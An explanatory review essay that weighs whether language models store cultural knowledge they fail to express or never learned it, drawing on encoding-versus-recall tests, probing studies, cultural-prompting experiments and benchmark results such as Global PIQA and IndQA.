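# Do Language Models Already Hold the Cultural Knowledge They Fail to Show?

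## The assumption, the rival claim and what each predicts

Large language models learn to predict text from very large collections of it, and their developers then adapt them to answer questions and follow instructions. How well they answer depends partly on whose customs the question concerns. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 90 papers and found that almost all of them reported a bias towards Western culture or better results in English. Some researchers think the models already have the missing knowledge but fail to use it, while others think the models never learned it because the training text contains too little of it. The cause matters in practice because rewording a question can only bring out what a model has learned.

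*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 9,261 scenarios covering 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The host should put it aside, because Indonesians do not open gifts immediately on receiving them, according to the Cultural Atlas, an online reference on national customs. A model that recommends unwrapping the gift on the spot fails the item, and it could fail for several reasons. The custom may have been missing from the training text, or too rare there for the model to retain it. The model may have retained the custom but not use it in response to this wording. The same model might describe the custom correctly when asked about Indonesian etiquette and still give the host the wrong advice. Or a false claim elsewhere in the prompt may have overridden the knowledge. Arif and colleagues note that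 a wrong answer alone does not show whether the knowledge is absent or overridden.

If the user never mentioned Indonesia, the answer is not clearly a mistake. When no country was named, the three models in that study defaulted to Anglophone norms, matching the documented norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries.

### Where a model's knowledge comes from

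Developers train a model in stages, and the two camps disagree partly about which stage causes the failure. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, mostly web pages, as training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Anything a model has learned about Indonesian gifts probably came from this stage. Post-training follows, using far smaller datasets of instructions paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), comparisons between better and worse answers (preference alignment) and, more recently, worked solutions to reasoning problems. It mainly shapes how the model answers, though it can also add facts or impair the model's recall of old ones.

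Inference is the use of a model after training. The parameters no longer change, so unless the developer has connected a search tool, an answer can draw only on the parameters and the prompt. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before answering, which takes more computation but adds no outside information. Latent knowledge is information in the parameters that does not appear in the model's ordinary answers.

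### What counts as cultural knowledge

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sorted 20 benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, by how they treat culture. Culture as knowledge means facts, traditions and symbols that a person can recall or identify, such as foods and holidays. Culture as preference means shared moral, social or political attitudes, which researchers usually take from surveys. Culture as dynamics, which the paper's abstract calls performance, means what people do with shared meanings in a particular setting and before a particular audience. Culture as bias concerns stereotypes, and its benchmarks test whether a model's output repeats them. The categories overlap (BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in 16 countries and regions, appears under both knowledge and dynamics). Most prominent benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference.

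The dispute over latent knowledge is easiest to state for facts, since a model either has or has not retained a fact about a given custom. For preferences, "holding" the knowledge means something looser, such as having a rough estimate of how a population divides over a question. For dynamics, it is hard to identify a single item that a model would store. For bias, the concern is instead that the model has learned a stereotype too well. A finding about festivals therefore may not apply to values or tact.

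The way nearly all of this work draws cultural boundaries is also disputed. In the survey by Adilazuarda and colleagues, none of the papers explicitly defined culture; 37 used region as a stand-in for it, 35 used language and 17 used both. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that nation-states are political constructions with much internal variety. They cite SeaExam, a benchmark that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and recommend treating the nation as one layer of identity among several. This matters for the latency question because, if people within a country disagree about a norm, a model may depart from the answer key without having forgotten or failed to learn anything.

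### The two claims

The latency assumption is that models already hold enough cultural knowledge and only need to be made to use it. Papers tend to state it briefly, to justify a method. In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) described their fine-tuning method as "activating" a model's internal culture knowledge. They thought the knowledge was there because simply telling Meta's LLaMA 3 to answer for a given culture brought its replies closer to that country's survey results, and because earlier work had shown that models can generate useful training data from what they already hold. *Self-Alignment* (2024) likewise asked whether researchers could "exploit existing knowledge about cultural values at inference time".

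Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, state the assumption most plainly. They write that because models train on culturally diverse text, much cultural knowledge "already exists implicitly" in them and researchers can extract it. Their extractions were better in English than in most local languages, which they took as a sign of uneven coverage. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) is more guarded and calls cultural knowledge "partially latent but structurally organized".

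The assumption is appealing partly because a method based on it needs no outside cultural data. Xu and colleagues pointed out that such data are scarce, especially for under-represented cultures. But if researchers cannot find fine-tuning data for a culture, the pretraining corpus probably contains little about it either, so the assumption is least secure for such cultures.

The data claim is that cultural failures come mainly from what the training data lack or under-represent. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) hypothesised that "cultural failures in LLMs stem from training data composition". They supported this with an audit in which explicit cultural content made up about 65 percent of a pretraining sample but under 1 percent of a reasoning dataset. They argued that most earlier approaches treat culture as something to fix at inference time, based on the "incomplete"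 assumption that the knowledge is present and only needs eliciting.

The word leaves room for knowledge that pretraining put in and a prompt can bring out, so it is milder than the paper's subtitle, *You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*. The paper's argument combines two mechanisms. Web text over-represents Western populations, so some knowledge may never enter the model. Post-training then pulls behaviour towards dominant norms, which could leave knowledge in place but out of reach, roughly as the latency assumption describes. Sahu and colleagues say they do not know how much of the cultural knowledge from pretraining the later stages erase. Until someone measures that, the post-training half of the argument does not clearly support either side.

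Other papers go further. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of short factual questions, finds that models often lack cultural knowledge while sounding certain. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) concludes that the models "have not learned Igbo culture in any language". Its main evidence is that models did better on the same 59 questions when they picked an answer from a list than when they gave an open-ended one. Most models also failed about as often in English as in Igbo. The study attributes success with the list to pattern matching. Someone who believes the models have latent knowledge could instead take the gap as a sign that they recognise answers they cannot produce, and the gap alone does not show which reading is right.

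The two claims are compatible in principle, and some researchers have held both. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies training data as the root cause of differing answers across languages, but also proposes a prompting method to improve those answers. The claims also don't match the usual division of methods. In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) sort the field into data-centric training and prompt-based inference. The method of Xu and colleagues is a form of training, yet it rests entirely on the assumption that the model already holds the knowledge, because the model writes its own training answers.

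### Stored, recalled, applied

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the model stores a cultural fact, whether it can recall it when asked, and whether it applies it without being asked.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates storage from recall. In an encoding failure, the model answers wrongly because it does not store the fact. In a recall failure, the model stores the fact but answers wrongly because the question does not bring it out. Accuracy scores look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Encoding failures call for larger models or broader pretraining data, while recall failures point to post-training or more computation at inference.

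Applying cultural knowledge is a further step. In China, a green hat suggests that a man's partner has been unfaithful, so it makes a bad gift. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, tested 2,021 such taboos with direct and indirect questions. A direct question asked whether one can give a green hat to a Chinese man. An indirect one included the taboo in an ordinary request, such as help choosing a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend. For 68 percent of the taboos in English, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, recognised the taboo when asked directly but failed to act on that knowledge when asked indirectly. It recognised and respected another 27 percent.

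Those figures probably overstate the gap. The direct questions are yes-or-no, so a guess is right half the time, and the model answered only 76 percent of the individual questions correctly even though it is counted in the breakdown as recognising about 95 percent of the taboos. The grading of the indirect requests was also strict, because a reply that avoided the harmful suggestion could still count as a violation if the model did not notice the trap. Even with a generous allowance for both, a large gap seems to remain. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports something similar outside the area of taboos, where models infer a user's background from conversational cues but do not use it in their answers.

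The mix of failures also depends on what the test requires. *KLEAR* (2026) sorted the errors of three Korean models on Korean benchmark questions. On questions that required only recall, 69.8 percent of the errors were knowledge failures and 21.1 percent were application failures, in which the model recalled the right knowledge but misused it. On questions that also required applying the knowledge to a case, application failures rose to between 36.6 and 44.0 percent, about level with knowledge failures. *KLEAR* warns that this comparison is not controlled, because the harder questions also draw on different knowledge. Still, the data claim will tend to look stronger on a benchmark that tests only recall than on one that tests advice-giving.

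A single study can support both sides. He and colleagues attribute the models' patchy knowledge of taboos in regions such as West and South Asia to unrepresentative training data, but attribute the models' violations of taboos to a mismatch between knowledge and behaviour.

### Eliciting and supplying

Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge it already holds, without telling it the answer. Supplying means putting the needed cultural fact into the prompt or the training data. In the Indonesian gift example, adding that the party takes place in Indonesia is elicitation, while adding that people there do not open gifts immediately is supplying.

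Arif and colleagues ran both versions across their scenarios. The figures below are the percentages of free-form answers that matched the documented norm.

| Prompt contains | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country (eliciting) | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Country and true norm (supplying) | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

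Naming the country raises scores a fair amount, and supplying the norm raises them by another 21 to 34 points. This remaining gap consists of cases where the model either lacks the norm or did not use it, and we cannot tell from the scores how many are of each kind. The last row shows that the models largely followed the stated norm even when it was false, so a high score after supplying the norm shows that a model can follow a statement but reveals very little about what it knew beforehand.

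The line between eliciting and supplying knowledge is not always sharp. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model first lists and explains the culture-specific terms in a sentence, then uses that list to translate the sentence. This improved translations, and it is still eliciting because every explanation came from the model itself. Tonga and colleagues elicited statements about daily life from GPT-4o and put them into the prompts of smaller models, supplying those models with GPT-4o's knowledge. *Self-Alignment* refers to existing knowledge but places human survey answers in the prompt, so its gains may come from either source.

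*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) is a harder case. It gives the model only the first token of the answer (a word or part of one) and has it produce the rest. The first token carries information because it rules out most wrong answers. The study therefore compares it with incorrect openings of the same answer type and prior probability, to check that the model is recalling the answer and not just following a hint.

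### What each claim predicts

The two claims predict different results for the main kinds of evidence. One kind, internal measurement, usually relies on a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from the numbers a model computes as it runs.

| Evidence | Latency assumption | Data claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without the fact | Large gains, including for cultures with little text online | Small gains, mostly for well-documented cultures |
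| Internal measurements | Probes find the right fact behind many wrong answers | Probes find little behind most wrong answers |
| Corpus frequency | Rare facts surface once the cue is right | Facts that the corpus lacks or barely mentions stay out of reach under any cue |
| Fine-tuning without new cultural content | Most of the possible gain | Little gain |
| Fine-tuning with new cultural content | Little beyond tuning without it | A clear further gain, mainly on what the new data cover |

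Calderon and colleagues found that models often store rare facts but have particular trouble recalling them, so a correlation between corpus frequency and accuracy fits both claims. Comparing fine-tuning with and without new content comes closest to a direct test, provided the two training sets match in size and format. Both claims are also matters of degree, and each may be right about different cases. A large model may hold knowledge of Japanese table manners that it fails to show, while a small one may lack knowledge of Igbo ritual.

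### Why a failed prompt does not prove absence

A model may store a custom even if it still gets the custom wrong after a researcher names the country, rewords the question ten ways and lets the model reason at length. Recall depends on how closely a question resembles the training text that contained the fact. Calderon and colleagues found facts that models could complete inside the original Wikipedia passage but could not give in answer to an ordinary question. *On the Tip of the Tongue* cites earlier work in which models scored the correct answer above every alternative but did not produce it even over extensive sampling.

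Success is ambiguous too. In the two-option version of Arif and colleagues' test, models chose the documented behaviour 70 to 78 percent of the time when no country was named, so many correct choices needed no knowledge of the country. *MSQA* cautions that an occasional right answer among repeated samples reflects chance variation rather than stable knowledge. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) shows that clearer questions can make missing knowledge easier to see. After its researchers rewrote vague Korean questions about images to make them explicit, the share of errors they traced to missing cultural knowledge rose from 12.7 to 19.0 percent. In one such error, models took orange bags beside a rural road for safety markers or wasp traps, when the bags hold sand for winter snow. Even an explicit question tests the knowledge in only one way, so a wrong answer does not prove that the knowledge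 is missing.

This asymmetry makes the latency assumption too hard to refute. If its defenders can blame every failure on a prompt that nobody has tried, no prompting experiment can count against it. Evidence that the knowledge is absent has to come from elsewhere, such as the failure of cues close to the source text. Probes that find nothing are less helpful, because a researcher can train the wrong probe as easily as write the wrong prompt. Where developers have released the training corpus, searching it gives stronger evidence, because a model cannot have memorised a custom that its training text never mentions, although it may still guess the custom from neighbouring ones.

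## Telling missing knowledge from knowledge a model fails to recall

If a model cannot produce a fact even after reading the text that originally surrounded it, the model probably does not store that fact. Calderon and colleagues built a test on this idea. They show a model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before a key name or date and ask it to continue. They then ask ordinary questions about the same fact without the passage. If the model completes the passage but fails the questions, that counts as a recall failure. The test needs only the model's answers, so the researchers could run it on commercial models whose parameters and training data are secret.

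### How the test works

One of the facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again. The Wikipedia text mentions Love and Money first and Paterson later. A direct question follows that order, naming the band and asking for the bassist. A reverse question names Paterson and asks for the band.

Each fact comes with ten questions. Two test encoding. In one, the model continues the passage from just before Paterson's name, and in the other, it reads the same passage, then answers a direct question. Four more test recall without the passage. Two of these are direct and two are reverse, and each direction has one wording close to Wikipedia's and one more conversational. The last four repeat the recall questions as multiple choice.

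A model answers every question eight times, and a second model grades the answers. The grade of a question *q* is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly right or wrong:

*g*(*q*) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Let *E* be the two encoding questions for a fact and *Q* the four recall questions. The two conditions are then:

- The model encodes the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one *q* in *E* (∃ *q* ∈ *E*: *g*(*q*) > 0.5).
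- The model knows the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for every *q* in *Q* (∀ *q* ∈ *Q*: *g*(*q*) > 0.5).

The conditions for encoding and recall differ on purpose, because one successful completion is enough to suggest that a fact is in the parameters, but an answer that appears under only one wording or in one direction is not dependable knowledge. Models answer the encoding questions immediately, since with time to reason they might work out a fact they never stored. They answer the recall questions twice, once immediately and once with "thinking", the paper's term for any intermediate reasoning before the answer.

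Each fact falls into one of five profiles, depending on the results. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for two commercial models and three sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models (12B means 12 billion parameters).

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 23.6 | 0.9 |
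| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 32.8 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 35.3 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the last profile, the model may have derived the answer from other facts or guessed correctly. Or it may have stored the fact in a way the two encoding questions did not detect.

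### What the models store and what they recall

The full study covered 2,150 facts and 13 models, which produced more than four million answers. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 percent. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 percent of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 percent. With thinking, these shares fell to 11 and 12 percent. Missing knowledge therefore explains few of these models' errors on this test.

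The results for small models are very different. Encoding failures fell from 85 percent of the facts in the 1B version of Gemma 3 to 23 percent in the 27B version, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better. Their figures can also be read as showing that recall improves with scale, since the 1B model directly recalled about 6 percent of the facts it encoded and the 27B model about 47 percent. On this reading, recall failures became more common mainly because the larger model had stored many more facts that it could fail to recall.

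The strongest models miss rare facts mostly because they fail to recall what they have encoded. The researchers compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones, so the recall gap was about four times the encoding gap. In the smaller Gemma models, the encoding gap was much wider. Page visits are only a rough guide to how often a fact occurs in training text.

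Models also do worse on reversed questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered the direct questions correctly for 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74 percent. Earlier researchers named this weakness the reversal curse. In multiple choice, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. The models could recognise answers that they could not produce, which suggests that one earlier explanation, that models learn a link in only one direction, is wrong. Difficulty producing answers could also explain the similar gap in the study of Igbo culture.

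In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20 percent of the facts it did not encode. This difference suggests that thinking mostly retrieves stored facts, since lucky guesses should not depend so heavily on what the model has stored. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reasoning helps models recall simple facts that are otherwise practically unreachable, although a model that invents facts while reasoning is more likely to end with a wrong answer.

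It is less clear whether a prompt alone can produce this gain. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they could, and that telling them to think step by step helped. But when Calderon and colleagues gave a similar prompt to the Gemma 3 models from 4B upwards, the models were more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight tries but less likely to be consistently right.

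### How much the definitions matter

The encoding condition is lenient and the knowledge condition is strict, which makes the design more likely to find recall failures. A model that completes the passage and answers three of the four questions correctly still counts as failing to recall the fact. GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions for about 35 percent of the facts it encoded, but it failed the direct questions for only 17 percent. For someone who needs the answer in only one direction, the rate of recall failure is about half the headline figure.

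The passage might also help a model work out an answer it never stored. The researchers excluded answers they considered easy to guess, but the average passage, at 116 words, still rules out many alternatives. The method may also undercount stored facts, because a third kind of cue might reveal some that neither encoding question detected. The choice of a 0.5 threshold seems to matter less. Even at 0.99, the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures still made up a large share of the errors.

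### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

A different way to look for stored facts is to measure whether a model's internal state separates right answers from wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a question as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Suppose some method *S* gives every candidate answer a score. The degree of knowledge is then

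*K* = (correct–incorrect pairs in which *S* scores the correct answer higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score may use any of the model's intermediate computations. The researchers call latent knowledge "hidden knowledge" and say it exists if an internal score gives a significantly higher average *K* than every external score. Their internal score came from a linear probe that they trained on other questions.

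The researchers asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it had not come up. In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked to name the manufacturer of the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The two correct and four incorrect candidates formed eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of generating the answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, the "True" score did so in five and the probe in all eight.

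On average, the probe found 40 percent more knowledge than the best external score, from 14 percent more for Llama to 57 percent more for Gemma. In 9 percent of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated that answer in 1,000 tries. Calderon and colleagues suggest that such facts may be more context-dependent than hidden, and that the right prompt could get the model to state them.

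The same experiment also shows that the knowledge models hold but fail to express may be limited. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2 percent of the time. When the researchers instead picked the sampled answer that the probe scored highest, accuracy rose to 23.7 percent. Even when the correct answer was always among the candidates, accuracy reached only 32.0 percent. A better probe might find more, and the researchers did not test larger models because of the cost. But these results are consistent with small models simply lacking many obscure facts.

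### What prompting could gain

The mix of failures matters even when scores are equal. Suppose a model correctly answers 60 out of 100 questions about each of two cultures. An encoding test then shows that most of its errors about culture A are recall failures, while most of its errors about culture B are encoding failures.

| Invented figures | Culture A | Culture B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
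| Recall failures | 30 | 8 |
| Encoding failures | 10 | 32 |
| Score if prompts recover half of the recall failures | 75 | 64 |
| Score if prompts recover all of them | 90 | 68 |

Recovering half, which is within the range that thinking achieved on Wikipedia facts, would add 15 points for culture A and 4 for culture B. Apart from lucky guesses and inferences, the model could not score above 68 on culture B without being given the missing facts. A researcher who worked only on culture A would have good reason to believe the latency assumption, and one who worked only on culture B would have good reason to believe the data claim.

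### Does the result carry over to culture?

Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to include it in pretraining. That makes sense for a study of recall, but it leaves the data claim almost untested, because the models were probably trained on all of these facts. Even the rare facts come from topics with their own Wikipedia page. The 95 to 98 percent figure is therefore good evidence that the strongest models retain encyclopaedia facts from their training, but little evidence about customs that appear in a handful of forum posts. The test cannot be run on a custom that nobody has written down, because there is no passage to complete.

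The researchers also kept only facts with a single correct answer that does not change over time. Many norms do not meet that standard, since they vary by region, generation and family. The standard is especially hard to meet with reverse questions. "What should an Indonesian host do with a wrapped gift?" may have one accepted answer, but "In which country do hosts put gifts aside?" probably has several.

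A less obvious difficulty is that norms are easy to guess. A bassist's name is one of thousands, but there are only two possible answers to whether a host opens a gift now or later. A model that knows nothing about the custom and picks one of the two at random each time has a 36 percent chance of being right in at least five of eight answers to a given question. That gives it a 59 percent chance of passing at least one of the two encoding questions, but less than a 2 percent chance of passing all four recall questions. More than half the time, the test would therefore classify missing knowledge as a recall failure. If the model repeated the same guess all eight times, this would happen about 70 percent of the time. Applying the method to etiquette would require longer answers, more options or a stricter threshold.

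Model size also limits the comparison. Arif and colleagues ran their gift-giving scenarios on models including Gemma-3-12B, which failed to encode 35 percent of the facts in the Wikipedia test, against 2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The finding that frontier models store nearly everything therefore doesn't show that a 12B model does, especially for topics with less coverage than those on Wikipedia.

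In large models, the result is most likely to hold for documented cultural facts, such as the date of a festival or the ingredients of a well-known dish. For these, recall is likely to be the main problem. Calderon and colleagues designed their procedure so that others could apply it to different collections of text, and the Cultural Atlas would be an obvious one to try.

### What scores on cultural benchmarks can show

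Most benchmarks report only accuracy, so their scores don't separate knowledge a model never encoded from knowledge it fails to recall. They still show where large gaps remain. The current version of *Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday knowledge in 136 language varieties, with 100 questions for each. More than 350 researchers contributed, and native speakers wrote or checked the questions. About 60 percent of the questions concern local foods, customs or other culturally specific topics. Each question has one right and one wrong option. The commercial models tested were versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3 and 3.1, and some of them averaged above 90 percent. On the *Global PIQA* leaderboard at LLM Stats, a third-party collection of scores, Gemini 3 Pro led with 93.4 percent in May 2026.

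Newer models have overtaken these in general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model a score of 53 on a general index in September 2026, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The index does not test cultural knowledge, so we cannot infer from the increase whether the remaining cultural gaps have closed.

A score above 90 percent is less impressive on two-option questions than on open ones. If a model guesses whenever it does not know, 90 percent correct means it knew 80 percent of the answers. The format also tests recognition, which Calderon and colleagues found to be much less sensitive than recall to the direction of a question. A model could pick the right option and still fail to produce the answer without seeing the options.

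Averages also hide low scores in the weakest languages. *Global PIQA* has a second, culture-neutral set of four-option questions, which the researchers translated into 131 language varieties. The table gives the best model's percentage score in four African languages, with the score corrected for guessing in brackets.

| Language | Culture-neutral questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92 (89) | 72 (44) |
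| Plateau Malagasy | 95 (93) | 76 (52) |
| Ekpeye | 33 (11) | 65 (30) |
| Isoko | 60 (47) | 96 (92) |

In Lingala and Plateau Malagasy, the best models handle the language well but do poorly on local matters. *Global PIQA* takes this as a sign of weak cultural knowledge. The right answer was also in front of the model, so a recall failure is less likely than with an open question, which favours the data claim. In Ekpeye, the models hardly cope with the language, so the low local score may reflect that more than any lack of cultural knowledge. Isoko's local questions were apparently far easier than its neutral ones, and the researchers caution that difficulty varies a lot between languages, so any one row can mislead. With 100 questions, a score of 72 also has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

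Low scores can result from how a benchmark was built. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents 2,278 questions on Indian culture in 12 languages, which 261 experts helped to create. Graders award points for each element that an ideal answer should contain. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed, which partly explains the low scores. According to the exam-preparation site Adda247, GPT-5 scored 34.9 percent at launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3 percent and GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 12.1 percent. Gemini had no part in the filtering but did no better than GPT-5, which suggests that the questions are hard for models in general. The questions also require reasoning, so a model may lose points even when it stores and recalls the relevant facts. The rise from 12.1 to 34.9 percent does not show whether newer models store more about India or make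 better use of what older models already stored.

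## Prompts that name the culture

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about a pumpkin in Japan, it answered green. The second question does not contain the answer, so the model had very probably stored the fact and failed to use it the first time. This study is the most direct evidence for the latency assumption. Researchers use the term "cultural prompting" for adding a country or culture to a prompt.

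### Asking in the language or naming the country

The researchers varied two things: the language of the question and whether the prompt began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

| | Country not stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | "In which city do I most likely live?" | "I live in Turkey. In which city do I most likely live?" |
| Turkish | The same question in Turkish (implicit) | The same two sentences in Turkish |

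Both prompts in the right-hand column count as explicit. The study tested seven models from 2024 in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. The models were GPT-4o, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Aya 8B, a model built for many languages.

The nearly 12,000 items came from four sets. Two pair common first names or large cities from the United States with those from another country. OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote the third, on food, drink, traditions and laws. The last is CulturalBench, an existing test from which the researchers removed the names of countries. Every question had two options, which the researchers presented in both orders because order can affect a model's choice. The table shows the percentage of Gemma 2 9B's answers that were local.

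| Test set | Items | Example of the choice | Country not stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 3,380 | Chicago or Istanbul | 42.6 | 100.0 |
| Names | 3,854 | Bill or Sergey | 60.7 | 90.9 |
| Written by o1-preview | 3,372 | Whiskey or rakı as the most common alcoholic drink | 55.7 | 78.6 |
| CulturalBench | 1,368 | Two ways of celebrating a festival | 75.2 | 86.0 |

Veselovsky and colleagues call the difference between the two conditions the explicit–implicit localization gap:

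gap = *P*(local answer | country stated, question in English) − *P*(local answer | question in the local language)

For Turkey, Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer 91.3 percent of the time when the prompt named the country and 56.0 percent when it didn't, a gap of about 35 points.

The formula changes the language as well as the context, so a model that is better at English than Turkish could show a gap even if stating the country made no difference. Language ability is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the researchers found that stating the country also worked consistently in the local languages.

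Most gaps were above 10 points. The largest, 68 points, was for Aya 8B in Bengali, despite that model's multilingual training. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 22 points for Gemma 2 27B and 35 for the 9B version, and 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 37 for the 8B version.

Putting one culture-specific word in front of the question, such as "baklava" or "lira" for Turkey, closed much of the gap in every model and language, even without naming the country. A few of these words came close to supplying the answer. "Istanbul", for example, was also an option in the city questions. But "baklava" contains no information about Turkish first names, so its effect on those questions has to come from what the model already associates with Turkey.

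With two options, a model could also score well by avoiding whatever looks American. The researchers therefore built a version with five options, one from each country, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer 84 to 91 percent of the time when the prompt stated the country and 22 to 42 percent when it did not.

### An open question or hidden knowledge?

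Part of the gap comes from ambiguous questions. Someone who asks in French which city they live in could be in Paris, Montreal or Dakar. When the prompt did not name a country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the city questions and 32 percent of the name questions, though it refused somewhat less often in the local languages. The analysis includes these refusals, so part of GPT-4o's gap reflects reasonable caution.

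Gemma 2 9B's share of American answers also rose, from 59.9 to 89.5 percent, when the prompt stated that the user lived in the United States. Few people would doubt that the model contains knowledge about America, so a gap of 30 points can appear simply because the question doesn't specify a country. A large gap shows that the model can produce the local answer, but it is a poor estimate of how much knowledge the model fails to show in ordinary use.

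The errors that remain after the prompt states the country matter more for the dispute over latent knowledge. Gemma 2 9B made few such errors on names and cities, which make up 60 percent of the items, but placing Istanbul in Turkey takes very little knowledge of Turkish culture. On CulturalBench, which comes closer to what other researchers mean by cultural knowledge, stating the country raised the score by only 11 points, to 86 percent, or about 72 percent after correcting for guessing. The test cannot show whether the other 28 percent of the answers were missing from the model or just harder to recall.

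All these tests also let the model recognise an answer rather than produce one. In the free-form test by Arif and colleagues, models scored much lower when the prompt named the country than when it supplied the norm. Naming the country seems to help less when there are no options to choose from, although the two studies also differ in their questions and models. Five languages, all with many millions of speakers, are also too few to settle the matter for cultures with little text online.

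Newer models still lean towards American answers. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages. The answers depended on the country, as with the emergency phone number, but the prompts named no country and offered no answer options. In the 11 non-English languages, the replies included the American answer 50 percent of the time, although it was correct for a relevant country only 26 percent of the time.

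Much of this excess was mild, since the model more often added an unnecessary American answer to the right local one (17.5 percent of replies) than replaced the local answer (6.5 percent). Training models to follow instructions increased the American bias in every model family, largely because the trained models listed more answers. This fits the idea that post-training changes which answers a model gives without necessarily erasing the others. Mor-Lan and colleagues also ran a version that stated the country. In that version, the more accurate models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors were American.

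*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models reproduced national gender patterns when asked about them directly but favoured men when generating media in Hindi, Yoruba or Swahili. Naming India, Nigeria or Kenya in English prompts produced no significant shift, so a test that only names countries in English could miss the skew towards men.

### What happens to stories

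Naming the country can make a model's writing more uniform. Veselovsky and colleagues gave models 24 open-ended requests, such as a recipe for a local dish or a story about a boy and his kite, sampled 30 replies to each, and scored how similar the replies were in meaning. Similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B when the prompt named the country, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. Both increases are small, and some narrowing is natural because a request for a Turkish recipe leaves fewer dishes to choose from.

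The replies also became more stereotyped, according to GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge. But it rated Gemma 2 9B's replies as more faithful to the culture in all five languages when the prompt stated the country. Both ratings may have risen partly because the culture now appeared in the text, since a story is unlikely to stereotype a culture it doesn't mention. Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that people from these cultures should evaluate the replies. When they changed the model's internal activations instead of the prompt, the replies stayed more varied.

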